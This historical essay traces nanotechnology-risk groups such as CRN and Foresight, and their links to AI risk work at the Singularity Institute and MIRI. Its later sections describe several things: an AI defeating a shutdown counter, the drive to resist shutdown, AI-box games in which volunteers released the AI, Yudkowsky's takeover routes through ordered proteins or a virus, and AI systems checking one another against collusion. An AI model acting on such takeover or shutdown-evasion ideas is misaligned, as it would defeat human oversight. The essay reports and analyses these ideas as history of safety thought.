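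In one scenario, the Gates Foundation offers $25 billion for molecular manufacturing in 2012 if the government matches it, and Congress puts in twice as much. The $75 billion goes in equal parts to medicine, energy and manufacturing. Researchers produce a vaccine in 2014 and the first nanofactory in 2016. The nanofactory is the size of a shipping container, partly because the program's advisors think people will find that size reassuring. A factory that can copy itself follows in 2018, and a year later Hitachi has one small enough for a kitchen counter.

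Stopping the goods as well as the travellers would have saved many lives. The nanofactory program goes well. Unlike the secret American program, it has public money and stated purposes, and people see the results on their own roofs. But politicians leave the question of control until the end, when there are factories in neighbourhoods all over the country and anyone can make almost anything.

In the story, the early factories cannot copy themselves, but hobbyist hackers soon add that ability to most of the older models, and nothing bad comes of it. This bears directly on CRN's own plan, because in 2003 Phoenix and Treder had thought that the controls on a nanofactory could be "virtually unbreakable". Four years later, the group they belonged to treated getting around such a limit as routine.

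### The other five

CRN's *Presidential Commission on Molecular Manufacturing* is written as an official inquiry, dated August 2019, into how the United States lost its lead. In the scenario, a medical study links 5,200 deaths to nanoparticles released during an antiviral campaign. Regulators respond with strict rules that also cover nanomanufacturing, and federal support for innovative research nearly stops for five years. The commissioners also blame leaders who ignored warnings from small non-governmental organizations. CRN was one of those organizations and had long wanted separate rules for particles and factories, so the commission's findings largely match CRN's own views.

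In CRN's scenario *And Not a Drop to Drink*, terrorists damage Singapore's water pipelines from Malaysia, and the country develops molecular manufacturing to make filters. The filters stop most germs but enclose a rare virus in a way that lets it reach the brain. Singapore resists international regulation and at first refuses to admit the fault. When it introduces general-purpose nanofactories in 2019, the United States reveals that it has secretly had the technology, along with hidden patents, and American companies sue for tens of billions of dollars.

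CRN's *Newshound Notebook* is the darkest of the scenarios. The Chinese state collapses in 2014, and a few hundred experts from its secret nanofactory program look for work. The United Nations offers them too little money and too much bureaucracy, so many go to the Pentagon and others to Russian military projects. In March 2018 tens of thousands of small drones largely destroy two cities in Pakistan. Nobody can trace the drones, governments agree on no arms control, and within two months a war that began between Israel and Iran has killed millions of people. A better policy had a real precedent in the centre that the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia set up in Moscow after the Soviet Union broke up, which gave former weapons scientists civilian work.

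In CRN's *A Goal Postponed*, nobody builds a nanofactory. Researchers get better at making precise structures from silicon and DNA, and each success draws interest away from machines that could build more machines. Officials gradually come to use the terms "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" for the work already under way. A small group trying to build with diamond cannot raise a few million dollars. In 2022 it announces a complete blueprint for a system that would make products at $100 a kilogram, ten million times cheaper than existing methods, and most people reply that they have heard such claims before.

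The last story, "Breaking the Fever", starts from global warming much worse than climate scientists had predicted, as Nanowerk summarized it. The other seven differ mainly in who succeeds first and how governments prepare:

| Scenario | First nanofactory | Policy that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Military Development | US military, 2017 | A declared program with civilian uses |
| Positive Expectations | No builder or date given | Open standards and certified parts, both adopted |
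| Negative Drivers | Public US program, 2016 | A ban on infected goods, and rules for factories before they spread |
| Presidential Commission | None by August 2019 | Separate rules for particles and factories, and steady funding |
| And Not a Drop to Drink | Singapore in 2019, with a secret US program alongside | Independent testing of the filters |
| A Goal Postponed | None by 2022 | A modest research grant |
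| Newshound Notebook | Unclear, with reported US military use by 2017 | Civilian jobs for the Chinese experts, and arms control |

Secret national programs turn out badly in several of the stories. Hidden American programs lead to a scandal in one and to lawsuits in another, and the hidden Chinese program in "Newshound Notebook" leaves its experts available to the highest bidder. But in "Secret Military Development" China also works in secret, and it wins quickly and gains the world's approval. The stories can show how secrecy might fail, but not how often it does, because the writers chose the endings. Even without "Secret Military Development", a planner could not safely conclude from them that openness is the robust choice.

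Safety regulation is a better example of what CRN meant by comparing scenarios. Strict international testing of new products would have caught Singapore's filters before they spread a brain disease. In the commission's story, strict rules written after a similar health scare shut down useful research and leave the country unprepared. A reader would need both stories to conclude that a robust policy would have to require tests of the particular product without halting work on everything else called nanotechnology.

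### The scenarios after 2022

The year 2022 passed without a nanofactory. "A Goal Postponed" came closest to what happened, and it was also the only story that plainly broke CRN's rule. Somebody in the group had evidently seen that success with simpler methods, together with a change in what the words meant, could leave the original goal without money or attention. The group could usefully have asked what CRN should do in that case, since an organization that depends on public concern about an approaching danger struggles when progress toward it stalls.

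CRN also weakened its test by fixing the date. A policy that works in seven futures with early nanofactories may be a poor use of effort if nanofactories arrive in 2070 or never. The 1991 scenarios in *Unbounding the Future* had the same gap, because all of them began with working assemblers.

Christine Peterson had only begun reading the eight scenarios when she wrote *Eight nanotechnology scenarios sketch possibilities* for Foresight's website. She advised readers who found the scenarios' dates too early to substitute dates that seemed plausible and keep reading. The point of a scenario, she wrote, was to stimulate thinking.

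Her advice works for some of the stories. A government could waste a secret lead in 2047 much as it does in 2017, and experts from a collapsed state would still need jobs. The advice works less well when the plot depends on its period, as in the Singapore story, where the trouble begins with a real water agreement that was due to expire in 2011. CRN's case for carrying out thirty studies at once and having treaties in place before the first factory also depended on an early date. With fifty years to spare, a government could reasonably fund the basic experiments first and wait for the results.

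Some of the background events came true without molecular manufacturing. Home 3D printers became ordinary products. Insurgents and armies began using small, cheap drones to carry explosives, and a pandemic that began in China disrupted world trade in 2020, though it was far less deadly than the Rot. These were reasonable predictions for 2007, but they do not support the group's view of nanofactories. They suggest that part of what CRN feared from the technology, cheap weapons in many hands and attacks that are hard to trace, can come from ordinary factories and workshops. Preparing for the drones in "Newshound Notebook" would have been useful to a government.

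AI plays little part in the stories, even though J. Storrs Hall had written for the Task Force about an AI takeoff a year earlier. "Positive Expectations" mentions "ultra-intelligent AI" only to say that it did not immediately follow.

### The 2008 chapter

Phoenix and Treder summed up their case for an academic audience in "Nanotechnology as Global Catastrophic Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Other chapters covered asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

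In the chapter, Phoenix and Treder argue mainly that molecular manufacturing poses a danger on that scale, because of what people could make with it and how fast, and that most other nanotechnology does not. As before, they treat war as the main risk and runaway replicators as a minor one.

Little of this was new to readers of CRN's website, but it now appeared in an edited book about threats to civilization. The chapter made clear which parts of a very broad field belonged in such a book. Like all of CRN's work, its argument about catastrophe is conditional on somebody building the factories. Phoenix also spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* in Oxford, where the program listed him as CRN's director of research.

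### How CRN ended

CRN was still active in late 2007. Phoenix posted notes from the roadmap conference on its blog during the talks. The Center planned to publish the scenarios in *Nanotechnology Perceptions* starting in early 2008, and Treder called them "only a beginning".

About a year later Treder left to run the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank chaired by Bostrom. According to IEET's *Opening Remarks* (2010), Treder was CRN's executive director for six years, which would put his departure around December 2008. This is consistent with Hughes's announcement in *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012* (2011) that Treder was stepping down after three years as the institute's managing director.

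James Hughes had been running IEET until a promotion at Trinity College left him less time for it, and he persuaded Treder to take over full-time. The two had known each other since 2001, and Treder had helped with the institute from its founding. Hughes mentions only his own shortage of time, and nothing he wrote suggests that CRN had run out of funds, but money may also have played a part, since CRN had no paid staff.

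The Center continued at least in name after Treder left, since he still sat on its Board of Advisors in February 2010. It is unclear how much work Phoenix and the volunteers did after 2008, or when the last newsletter and blog post appeared. Other nanotechnology blogs were closing or changing their subject around the same time, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Shrinking Nanotechnology Blog Universe* lists several of them.

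## How people and ideas moved into AI risk work

In February 2009, about two months after Treder left CRN, Michael Vassar announced that he was the new president of the Singularity Institute. Vassar had written one of the essays for CRN's Task Force. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins had founded the Institute in 2000 to build a safe, self-improving AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, according to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its connections with Foresight predate its founding.

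### Yudkowsky and the Foresight gatherings

In May 2000 Foresight invited 200 people to Palo Alto for a weekend called "Confronting Singularity". A singularity is a period of change so rapid, usually because of smarter-than-human minds, that nobody can foresee what follows. The invitation, Foresight Institute's *Engines of Creation 2000* (2000), lists AI as one of nine topics, alongside nanoweapons, life extension and patent abuse. Foresight believed some forecasts would still be useful despite a singularity, and hoped to influence the outcome by changing the initial conditions. Foresight also ran a betting market of the kind Hanson had proposed. Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports that the market gained two claims that year about how and when AI would appear.

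Yudkowsky, who was 20, used the weekend as a deadline and published a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" the day before the gathering began. The paper is about how to build a program that can understand and rewrite its own code. He announced the new version on the Foresight Institute's news site and offered it for review.

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute two months later, but the gathering probably did not give them the idea. Yudkowsky (1999) had already proposed such an institution in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he circulated on 1 January 2000. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), an encyclopedia entry reposted on a blog, he and Brian Atkins had met on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life.

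A few days later, Brian Atkins told a mailing list that the gathering had been great for meeting people and finding funding, but that most participants knew less than he did about the subject and very few wanted to bring the singularity closer. He was disappointed that Foresight seemed determined to concentrate on nanotechnology rather than pursue other routes too. His complaint suggests that Foresight left room for a separate organization more than it inspired one.

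The two groups stayed on good terms. By April 2001 Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate of Foresight. That month the news page of the Foresight Institute (2001) carried his notices that the Singularity Institute could accept tax-deductible donations and that a draft on "Friendly AI" was open for comment. He hoped to discuss the draft at that weekend's gathering, which included a special session on the singularity. The finished work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), opens with an endorsement from Drexler, who wrote as chairman of Foresight that it had begun to fill in a large blank spot in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky spoke at another Foresight gathering in 2003.

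### Advisors, a president and a patron

Christine Peterson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom became the first two members of the Singularity Institute's advisory board in October 2004, according to *Yudkowsky*. Another reposted encyclopedia entry, *Singularity Institute* (2011), shows that Peterson was still on the board in 2011. An advisory seat is evidence of trust between two organizations, but it is little evidence of how much advice anyone asked for or took. Peterson later wrote about computer security, nanotechnology and AI as related dangers in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, with Miller and Duettmann.

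Vassar's move is easier to trace, but he brought over few of CRN's policy ideas. His Task Force essay was about business, and his interests at the Singularity Institute were broad. Its staff told GiveWell (2011) that he wanted to organize good thinkers to solve important problems outside AI.

The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute much of its early financial security. He matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the advisory board that February. In a comment published in Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, executive director Tyler Emerson credited Thiel's interest partly to the Institute's vision and especially to Yudkowsky's work. The post described the Institute as successfully copying "the Foresight model" of attracting interest and investment to a field. This was an outsider's impression, but both organizations used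 public conferences, famous advisors and a circle of committed donors.

J. Storrs Hall, who had moderated Foresight's internet discussion group and argued with Smalley over assemblers, published *Beyond AI: Creating the Conscience of the Machine* in 2007. Hall argued that people should give machines a moral sense and that such machines might behave better than people. He was more optimistic about this than the Singularity Institute had become by then.

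Drexler moved to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, and published his main work on AI there in 2019.

### Older warnings about AI

These careers show that the two fields shared people, but not that AI risk work took its ideas from Foresight. Its central idea clearly did not come from there. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

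Five years earlier, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that if people cannot easily interfere with a machine, they had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. Both men were writing more than twenty years before Foresight existed. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists Good and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "singularity", among the scientists who turned the subject from fiction into serious speculation.

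Another explanation for the shared membership is that Drexler, Bostrom, Hanson, Minsky and Yudkowsky were all prominent among the Extropians, according to *a double feature on the extropians*. An idea found at both Foresight and the Singularity Institute may have reached each of them from that group. Work on nanotechnology therefore influenced some of the AI risk thinkers' ideas more than others.

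### Guidelines for machines that nobody had built

The Singularity Institute published its "Guidelines on Friendly AI" on 14 June 2001, almost exactly a year after Foresight put its own guidelines on the web. Yudkowsky calls them analogous to Foresight's. He does not seem to have said that he was following Foresight's example, but as a Foresight Senior Associate he must have known of it. Both documents recommended that developers adopt safety features well before they needed them. Yudkowsky wanted the features in place early because adding them later to a more advanced system might be difficult.

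One of his proposals, "controlled ascent", resembles Foresight's limits on replicators. An AI that improves its own code would count the improvements it had made since its programmers last checked on it. In his example, it would stop trying to improve after 50,000 and call the programmers. If the count still reached 51,000, the AI would save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 separate code would force it to. The AI would stop improving if its programmers stopped checking on it, just as replicators would stop multiplying if people stopped supplying the vitamin that Foresight wanted them to depend on.

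Within a year of founding the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had identified a fundamental difference between controlling replicators and controlling AI. A replicator cannot notice that it depends on a vitamin or look for a substitute, but an AI might notice its counter. A moderately advanced program could discover that something had shut it down for eight hours, conclude that this interfered with its goals and remove the cause. Past that stage, he wrote, the safeguard works only if the AI agrees with the reason for it.

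The Friendly AI guidelines were also much harder to check than the nanotechnology guidelines. An engineer can test whether a machine copies itself in river water. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) that several recommendations depended on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without any rigorous standard for them. He feared that a wealthy company or government could define the words to suit itself and still claim to comply.

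Foresight probably influenced this idea, but Foresight had taken its own model from the biologists at Asilomar. AI researchers could have drawn on Asilomar directly.

### Defences first, and AI before nanotechnology

Drexler's 1986 plan required the active shield to be ready before dangerous replicators spread. Bostrom turned this into a general rule, which he called differential technological development, in "Existential Risks" (2002), a paper on dangers that could end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Governments and researchers may be unable to stop a technology, but they can try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, one of his examples, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means of attack.

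Bostrom drew directly on the nanotechnology circle. His list of sudden disasters puts deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth and accidental gray goo sixth, so he kept Drexler's ranking of abuse above accidents. He thanked Freitas, Gubrud and Treder for comments on drafts, along with the audience at a session of Foresight's April 2001 gathering.

Bostrom's version is more useful than Drexler's because it does not need a leading force with a monopoly. A funding agency can apply it to a small research budget. But people must be able to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, which is difficult when the defence works in the same way as the weapon. Kurzweil thought this might be true of a shield against replicators.

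Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to whether AI or nanotechnology should come first. He argued that safe AI would do more to reduce the danger from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to reduce the danger from AI. In his view, a Friendly AI working as a researcher could develop defences first and refuse to design weapons, so people should try to build it before nanotechnology.

He also opposed delay because more powerful computers reduce the ingenuity needed to build an AI, but not the ingenuity needed to make it friendly. Eventually, people who could never have solved the safety problem would be able to build an AI. He thought humanity might survive if ten leading projects were competing, but not a hundred.

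He aimed his arithmetic about risk at people who wanted to stop everything. Suppose a policy has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger, and otherwise leads to a 90 per cent chance of extinction. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent. Going ahead with a 20 per cent risk of extinction would be far better, but somebody who regards every such risk as equally unacceptable might choose the first policy because it offers some chance of avoiding all danger. In a mailing-list post from the same year, Yudkowsky accused Bill Joy of this mistake and warned that slowing down could leave AI or nanotechnology to rogue groups working in secret.

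The calculation is correct, but its conclusion depends entirely on invented percentages. The argument for hurrying toward AI also assumed that nanotechnology would arrive soon. If nanofactories were many decades away, there was no need to rush one dangerous technology for protection against another. When nanofactories did not appear, one of the main early arguments for building AI quickly no longer applied.

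In 2001 Yudkowsky also imagined that a successful AI might use its power to become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. He reasoned that a world of many independent superintelligences would sooner or later include an aggressor. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that a hundred of them would include none would be about 37 per cent.

Under a Sysop, people could do as they liked with their own share of matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an error message. CRN's nanofactory, proposed two years later, was to refuse weapon designs in much the same way, although there is no sign that Phoenix and Treder took the idea from Yudkowsky. The Sysop was closer to Drexler's active shield, but the AI would run the defence instead of only designing it, so the outcome would depend on the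 AI's own goals.

### Copying and improving

Runaway copying and runaway improvement are both self-reinforcing. A replicator makes more replicators, and an AI that designs AI may produce a better designer. Good described the intelligence explosion 21 years before *Engines of Creation*, so the idea did not come from the book's warning about replicators. The resemblance probably made it easier for Foresight's members to accept.

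The mathematics is also different. Drexler's replicators double at a constant rate, so 36 doublings take 36 times as long as one. An AI that speeds up its own development might make each doubling of ability take less time than the one before. If the first takes a time *T* and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.9, 36 doublings take just under ten years, and in this model no number of doublings would take longer than ten. If *r* is 1.1, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, 36 doublings take about 299 years. An error in the copying time makes little difference to Drexler's conclusion, but a small error in *r* can change the forecast for AI from an explosion to slow progress. Nobody in 2001 could measure *r*.

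The two processes also have different limits. Replicators need matter and energy, so Freitas could estimate their limits from physics. An AI needs computers, data and experiments, and it may also run out of improvements it is clever enough to find, so a simple heat calculation can't show where it would stop.

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about whether a single AI project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought one might, and he gave the example of a group that builds the first nanofactories and can then make everything it needs without trading with anybody. Hanson expected improvements to come from many separate firms that bought and copied one another's advances, as they had in earlier economic growth. The picture of a small group that outgrows the world economy came from nanotechnology, though the idea of self-improvement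 did not.

### Drexler's alternative

Drexler took a position closer to Hanson's in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had usually pictured a superintelligence as an agent, a single system that pursues its own goals over a long period. Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building such an agent.

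Drexler started from how people develop AI. Researchers gather data, propose designs, train systems and test them, and AI can take over more and more of these tasks. Progress then speeds up because the whole research process improves, without any program having to rewrite itself. The process produces a growing range of services, including the development of new services. Each service does a limited job with limited resources and then stops. Together, they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, and he called this "comprehensive AI services".

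In 2019, Drexler proposed a kind of factory for software to replace the self-improving agent, much as he had earlier proposed the nanofactory to replace free-floating replicators. In both cases he tried to show that the dangerous machine was unnecessary.

Drexler also returned to the question, left open in *Engines of Creation*, of why anyone should trust AI systems to control other AI systems. He now proposed having several systems with different training and information check one another's work on a narrow question. Collusion would be difficult among systems that share no history and gain nothing from each other's success. This is a good answer, but it is weaker if the systems all derive from the same model or learned from the same data.

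The main objection is economic. A customer who wants a company run or a research project finished would rather hand over the whole job than manage a hundred separate services, so somebody will connect the services into an agent or train one directly. Drexler showed that people don't have to build agents, but he did not deny that they could, and as with nanofactories, they may do so even if the danger is unnecessary.

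### How an AI might get hands

Nanotechnology most clearly influenced AI risk work through arguments about how a program could gain power over the physical world. An AI that exists only on computers depends on people to run the power stations and build the chips. It cannot safely get rid of people until it has another way to make things, and molecular manufacturing would provide one.

In 2001, Yudkowsky described how an AI might obtain nanotechnology. Commercial laboratories already made DNA to order, and others turned DNA into proteins. A protein's sequence determines how it folds, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. If an AI could work out how any sequence would fold, it could design proteins that acted as molecular machines and order them. Yudkowsky thought this would give the AI nanotechnology in about the time the laboratories took to fill an order. He added that such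 an AI would probably be enormously powerful even without nanotechnology.

He gave more detail in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that also included Phoenix and Treder's chapter. The AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, then uses payment or deception to get somebody to mix the proteins that arrive by post. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker, and builds a better machine. This is Merkle's broadcast architecture, but the AI controls the transmitter, so a feature intended for safety helps the AI take over.

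In 2022 Yudkowsky published a shorter and harsher version. Its final machines are "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air, spread around the world on the wind, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. The scenario combines the gray dust and the quietly multiplying attackers in Freitas's 2000 paper, on which Yudkowsky had commented.

Events have since tested part of the original argument. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Yudkowsky noted that critics had once doubted whether even a superintelligence could do this, and he was right that AI could. But in 2001 he had written that solving the folding problem would be enough for nanotechnology, and years after AlphaFold 2 nobody has a nanofactory. Predicting the shape of a given protein turned out to be much easier than designing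 a set of proteins that work together as a programmable machine. A far more capable AI might manage that too, but the remaining steps are the ones Drexler and Smalley disagreed about.

Yudkowsky offered the nanotechnology example as a lower bound. It was one method he could think of, and a smarter opponent would probably find a better one. A reader who agrees with Smalley can still worry about an AI that spreads diseases, hires people or controls ordinary robots. But those methods are slower, and some leave the AI dependent on human industry for years. Without nanotechnology, the claim that an AI could win within days of deciding to try is much weaker, and people would have more time to notice and respond.

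MIRI's later writing relies less on nanotechnology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, stress that nobody can predict exactly how a superior intelligence would win, just as a beginner cannot predict a chess program's moves. In their fictional takeover, an engineered virus does much of the early damage. This is a sounder way to make the argument because it does not depend on a disputed branch of chemistry.

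### Safe designs and voluntary rules

Drexler and the Foresight Guidelines both held that careful design would prevent accidents, though not attacks, because an engineer could leave out the dangerous parts. Yudkowsky argued similarly in 2001 that an AI would not resent its makers or crave power unless somebody built those feelings into it, since people have them only because of evolution.

AI risk thinkers later found that argument much less reassuring. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. An AI that plans well may therefore seek resources and resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to. If the danger comes from competence at pursuing a goal, designers cannot remove it by leaving out a dangerous part.

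They also lost confidence in sealed laboratories like Drexler's, which would let out only information. To test whether that would be safe with an AI, Yudkowsky played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who had promised to keep it locked up. Timelines lists three of these games between 2002 and 2005, and the volunteer let him out each time. He kept the conversations secret, and three volunteers are too few to prove much, but the games made it harder to assume that people would keep refusing to release an AI just because they could refuse.

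The Singularity Institute took longer to give up on voluntary action. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable. He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle safety well. A month after Congressman Brad Sherman questioned Peterson and Kurzweil about machine intelligence, Hibbard called Yudkowsky's position a fundamental error and complained that people on Yudkowsky's mailing list had resented the prospect of regulation. He argued that the companies and governments paying for the largest machines, not the researchers, would decide the machines' values. He wanted a public agency to monitor the work and enforce rules, as agencies already did for cars and household chemicals.

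MIRI still opposed restrictions several years later. Its *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that a restrictive global treaty would be very difficult to enforce, because of AI's benefits and the advantage it gives competitors, and that developing Friendly AI is the better course. Drexler had rejected a ban on assemblers for much the same reasons.

By 2025 MIRI had reversed its position. Yudkowsky and Soares called for an international ban on building superintelligence, and MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that November. It would limit the computation developers may use to train a system and require monitoring of large collections of AI chips. This partly answers Drexler's objection that inspectors could never find a microscopic replicator in a basement. The most advanced AI has needed specialized chips from a few manufacturers, in buildings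 that use as much electricity as a town, so for now inspectors can look for those chips and buildings.

That advantage shrinks as developers learn to do more with less computation, so the draft would also restrict some research on better methods. This comes close to the relinquishment that Joy proposed in 2000 and that Yudkowsky listed as a harmful policy in 2001.

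## Why work on nanotechnology risk faded

At the Future of Humanity Institute's conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008, the organizers passed round an informal survey that asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
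|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Nanotechnology weapons and AI tied as the likeliest causes of extinction. Like Drexler, the participants worried much more about weapons than about accidents.

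These figures are rough. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, although some may have meant zero. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower for all wars together than for nanotechnology weapons alone, which makes sense only if participants expected much of the danger to come from terrorists or individuals. People who attend a conference on catastrophe, with CRN's founders among the speakers, are more likely than most to take such weapons seriously. The survey is therefore better evidence of what this group worried about in 2008 than of how large the danger was.

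### What remained by 2022

Nanotechnology stayed on lists of global dangers for some years, though hardly anyone was working on its risks. The news story *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'* describes one such list from the Global Challenges Foundation, which warned that molecular manufacturing could make large arsenals easy to build.

In June 2015 GiveWell's Open Philanthropy project published a brief study of the subject for donors, drawing mainly on conversations with five people. They disagreed about how soon molecular manufacturing might arrive, and the study found no scientific consensus that it was possible. In 2013 Foresight had revenue of $814,135, and its sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, had $2,194. Open Philanthropy could find no figures for CRN. The study concluded that the technology received little attention but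 did not yet pose a significant risk.

Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, returned to the subject in 2022. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin (2022) estimated that their movement had at most the equivalent of half a full-time researcher working on it at any time in the previous five years. He thought Foresight had between a fifth and three-fifths of one. That August, Benjamin Hilton's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2022), an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, attributed to Snodin an estimate of about one full-time worker in total.

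Snodin also estimated when the technology might arrive, using a definition somewhat broader than molecular manufacturing. He gave it a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible. If it is possible, he thought it had an even chance of existing by about 2110. He put the chance of it arriving by 2040 and before transformative AI at 1 to 2 per cent, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

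Such an AI might also develop the technology itself. Snodin assumed a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the nanotechnology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then follow before 2040:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 0.03.

Adding this 3 per cent to the first figure gave him 4 to 5 per cent overall. He called the numbers "very made up".

They still allow a rough comparison with the 2008 survey. If the technology has a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible, and an even chance of existing by 2110 if it is possible, then it has a 10 to 35 per cent chance of existing by 2110. For its weapons to carry a 5 per cent risk of extinction, they would have to kill everyone in between one in seven and one in two of the futures in which the technology exists. That is a very pessimistic view of what governments and terrorists would do, though some people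 might hold it.

80,000 Hours first rated the problem "Potentially top depending on fit", but later rated it only "Sometimes recommended". Two years after Snodin's review, Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) complained in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that older, speculative papers often dominated the literature.

### Slow science or blocked money

The simplest explanation for the decline is that nanofactories did not arrive, and it is hard to keep donors and volunteers concerned about a danger that does not seem to be getting closer. Phoenix said in 2003 that nanofactories might take only ten years. Snodin guessed in 2022 that researchers had come perhaps a tenth of the way in 35 years. He also thought the technique of moving single atoms with a microscope tip, which IBM scientists had used in 1989, had not improved very much since.

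Drexler thought progress was slow because there was little coordinated effort to develop the technology. *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records his account of the National Research Council's 2006 review. He said there had been pressure first to prevent the feasibility study and then to make it negative, at a time when leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington were especially hostile. The Council recommended experiments, but the recommendation was missing from the executive summary and attracted little attention. Drexler also said that the 2007 roadmap, which Foresight had helped to sponsor, lacked influential participants and that its recommendations were too diffuse.

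Phoenix gave a similar account in GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). He said scientists working on molecular manufacturing began to face limits on their careers in the mid-1990s. He gave two reasons: some colleagues doubted that it was possible, and leaders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) and an industry group feared that talk of its risks would cost the whole field money. The NNI began only in 2000, so the second reason cannot explain the early limits, and ordinary skepticism is a better explanation for them.

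Two books develop the complaint about funding. In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler argued that the federal program had won support by promising atomic precision and then turned away from that goal. J. Storrs Hall, who had joined Drexler in answering Smalley, argued in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) that central funding helps established scientists keep out newcomers. Both men had devoted much of their careers to the idea, which made it easier to blame its opponents than to conclude that they had underestimated its difficulty.

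Outside historians support part of their account. McCray, Mody and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Nanotechnology's Origins, Institutions, and Communities*, found that the NNI built on existing laboratories, instruments and research groups, many of them in microelectronics. Scientists who used probe microscopes, for example, had been doing their work for years before it was called "nanotechnology" and became a federal priority. The word and the money did go mainly to other research, but most of that research had not grown out of Drexler's program. The National Science Foundation, a major funder of nanotechnology, also paid for this history, but that does not seem to have made the historians flatter the field. They concluded that it had produced very little knowledge that older sciences would not have produced anyway.

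The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler, denied that opposition had held back molecular manufacturing. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he estimated that investment in scanning tunnelling microscopy, a crucial part of the approach that builds with hard materials, had been on the order of £1 billion. Funding for moving atoms with microscopes fell because the hoped-for advances did not come. Jones favoured softer, more biological nanotechnology, so he had a preference about where money should go. He conceded that specialization and competition in American science may have discouraged projects as ambitious as Drexler's.

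Private funding offers a partial test. Snodin guessed that $10 million to $100 million a year was going to fairly well-directed work on advanced nanotechnology, mostly at Zyvex and in a project at the company Canadian Bank Note. Phoenix had put spending on molecular manufacturing at only about $1 million a year in 2014, so nobody seems to have had a reliable figure. Zyvex's founder believed in the assembler without any persuasion from Washington, yet the company never built one, which supports Jones. However, both projects used microscope tips. Drexler had come to prefer starting with proteins and DNA, and little work on that approach had been aimed at his goal. More money might have advanced it, but there is no sign that opponents stopped a technology that was nearly ready.

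### Toxic particles and an embarrassing image

In the same years, officials came to focus on toxicity. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, reviewed nearly 90 scholarly papers from 2003 to 2013 on how to govern nanotechnology. The earliest often discussed whether nanotechnology was unique and the risk of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. From about 2006, the papers dealt more with the uncertain health effects of particles and gaps in existing law. From about 2010, proposals for voluntary codes and gradual adjustments became more common.

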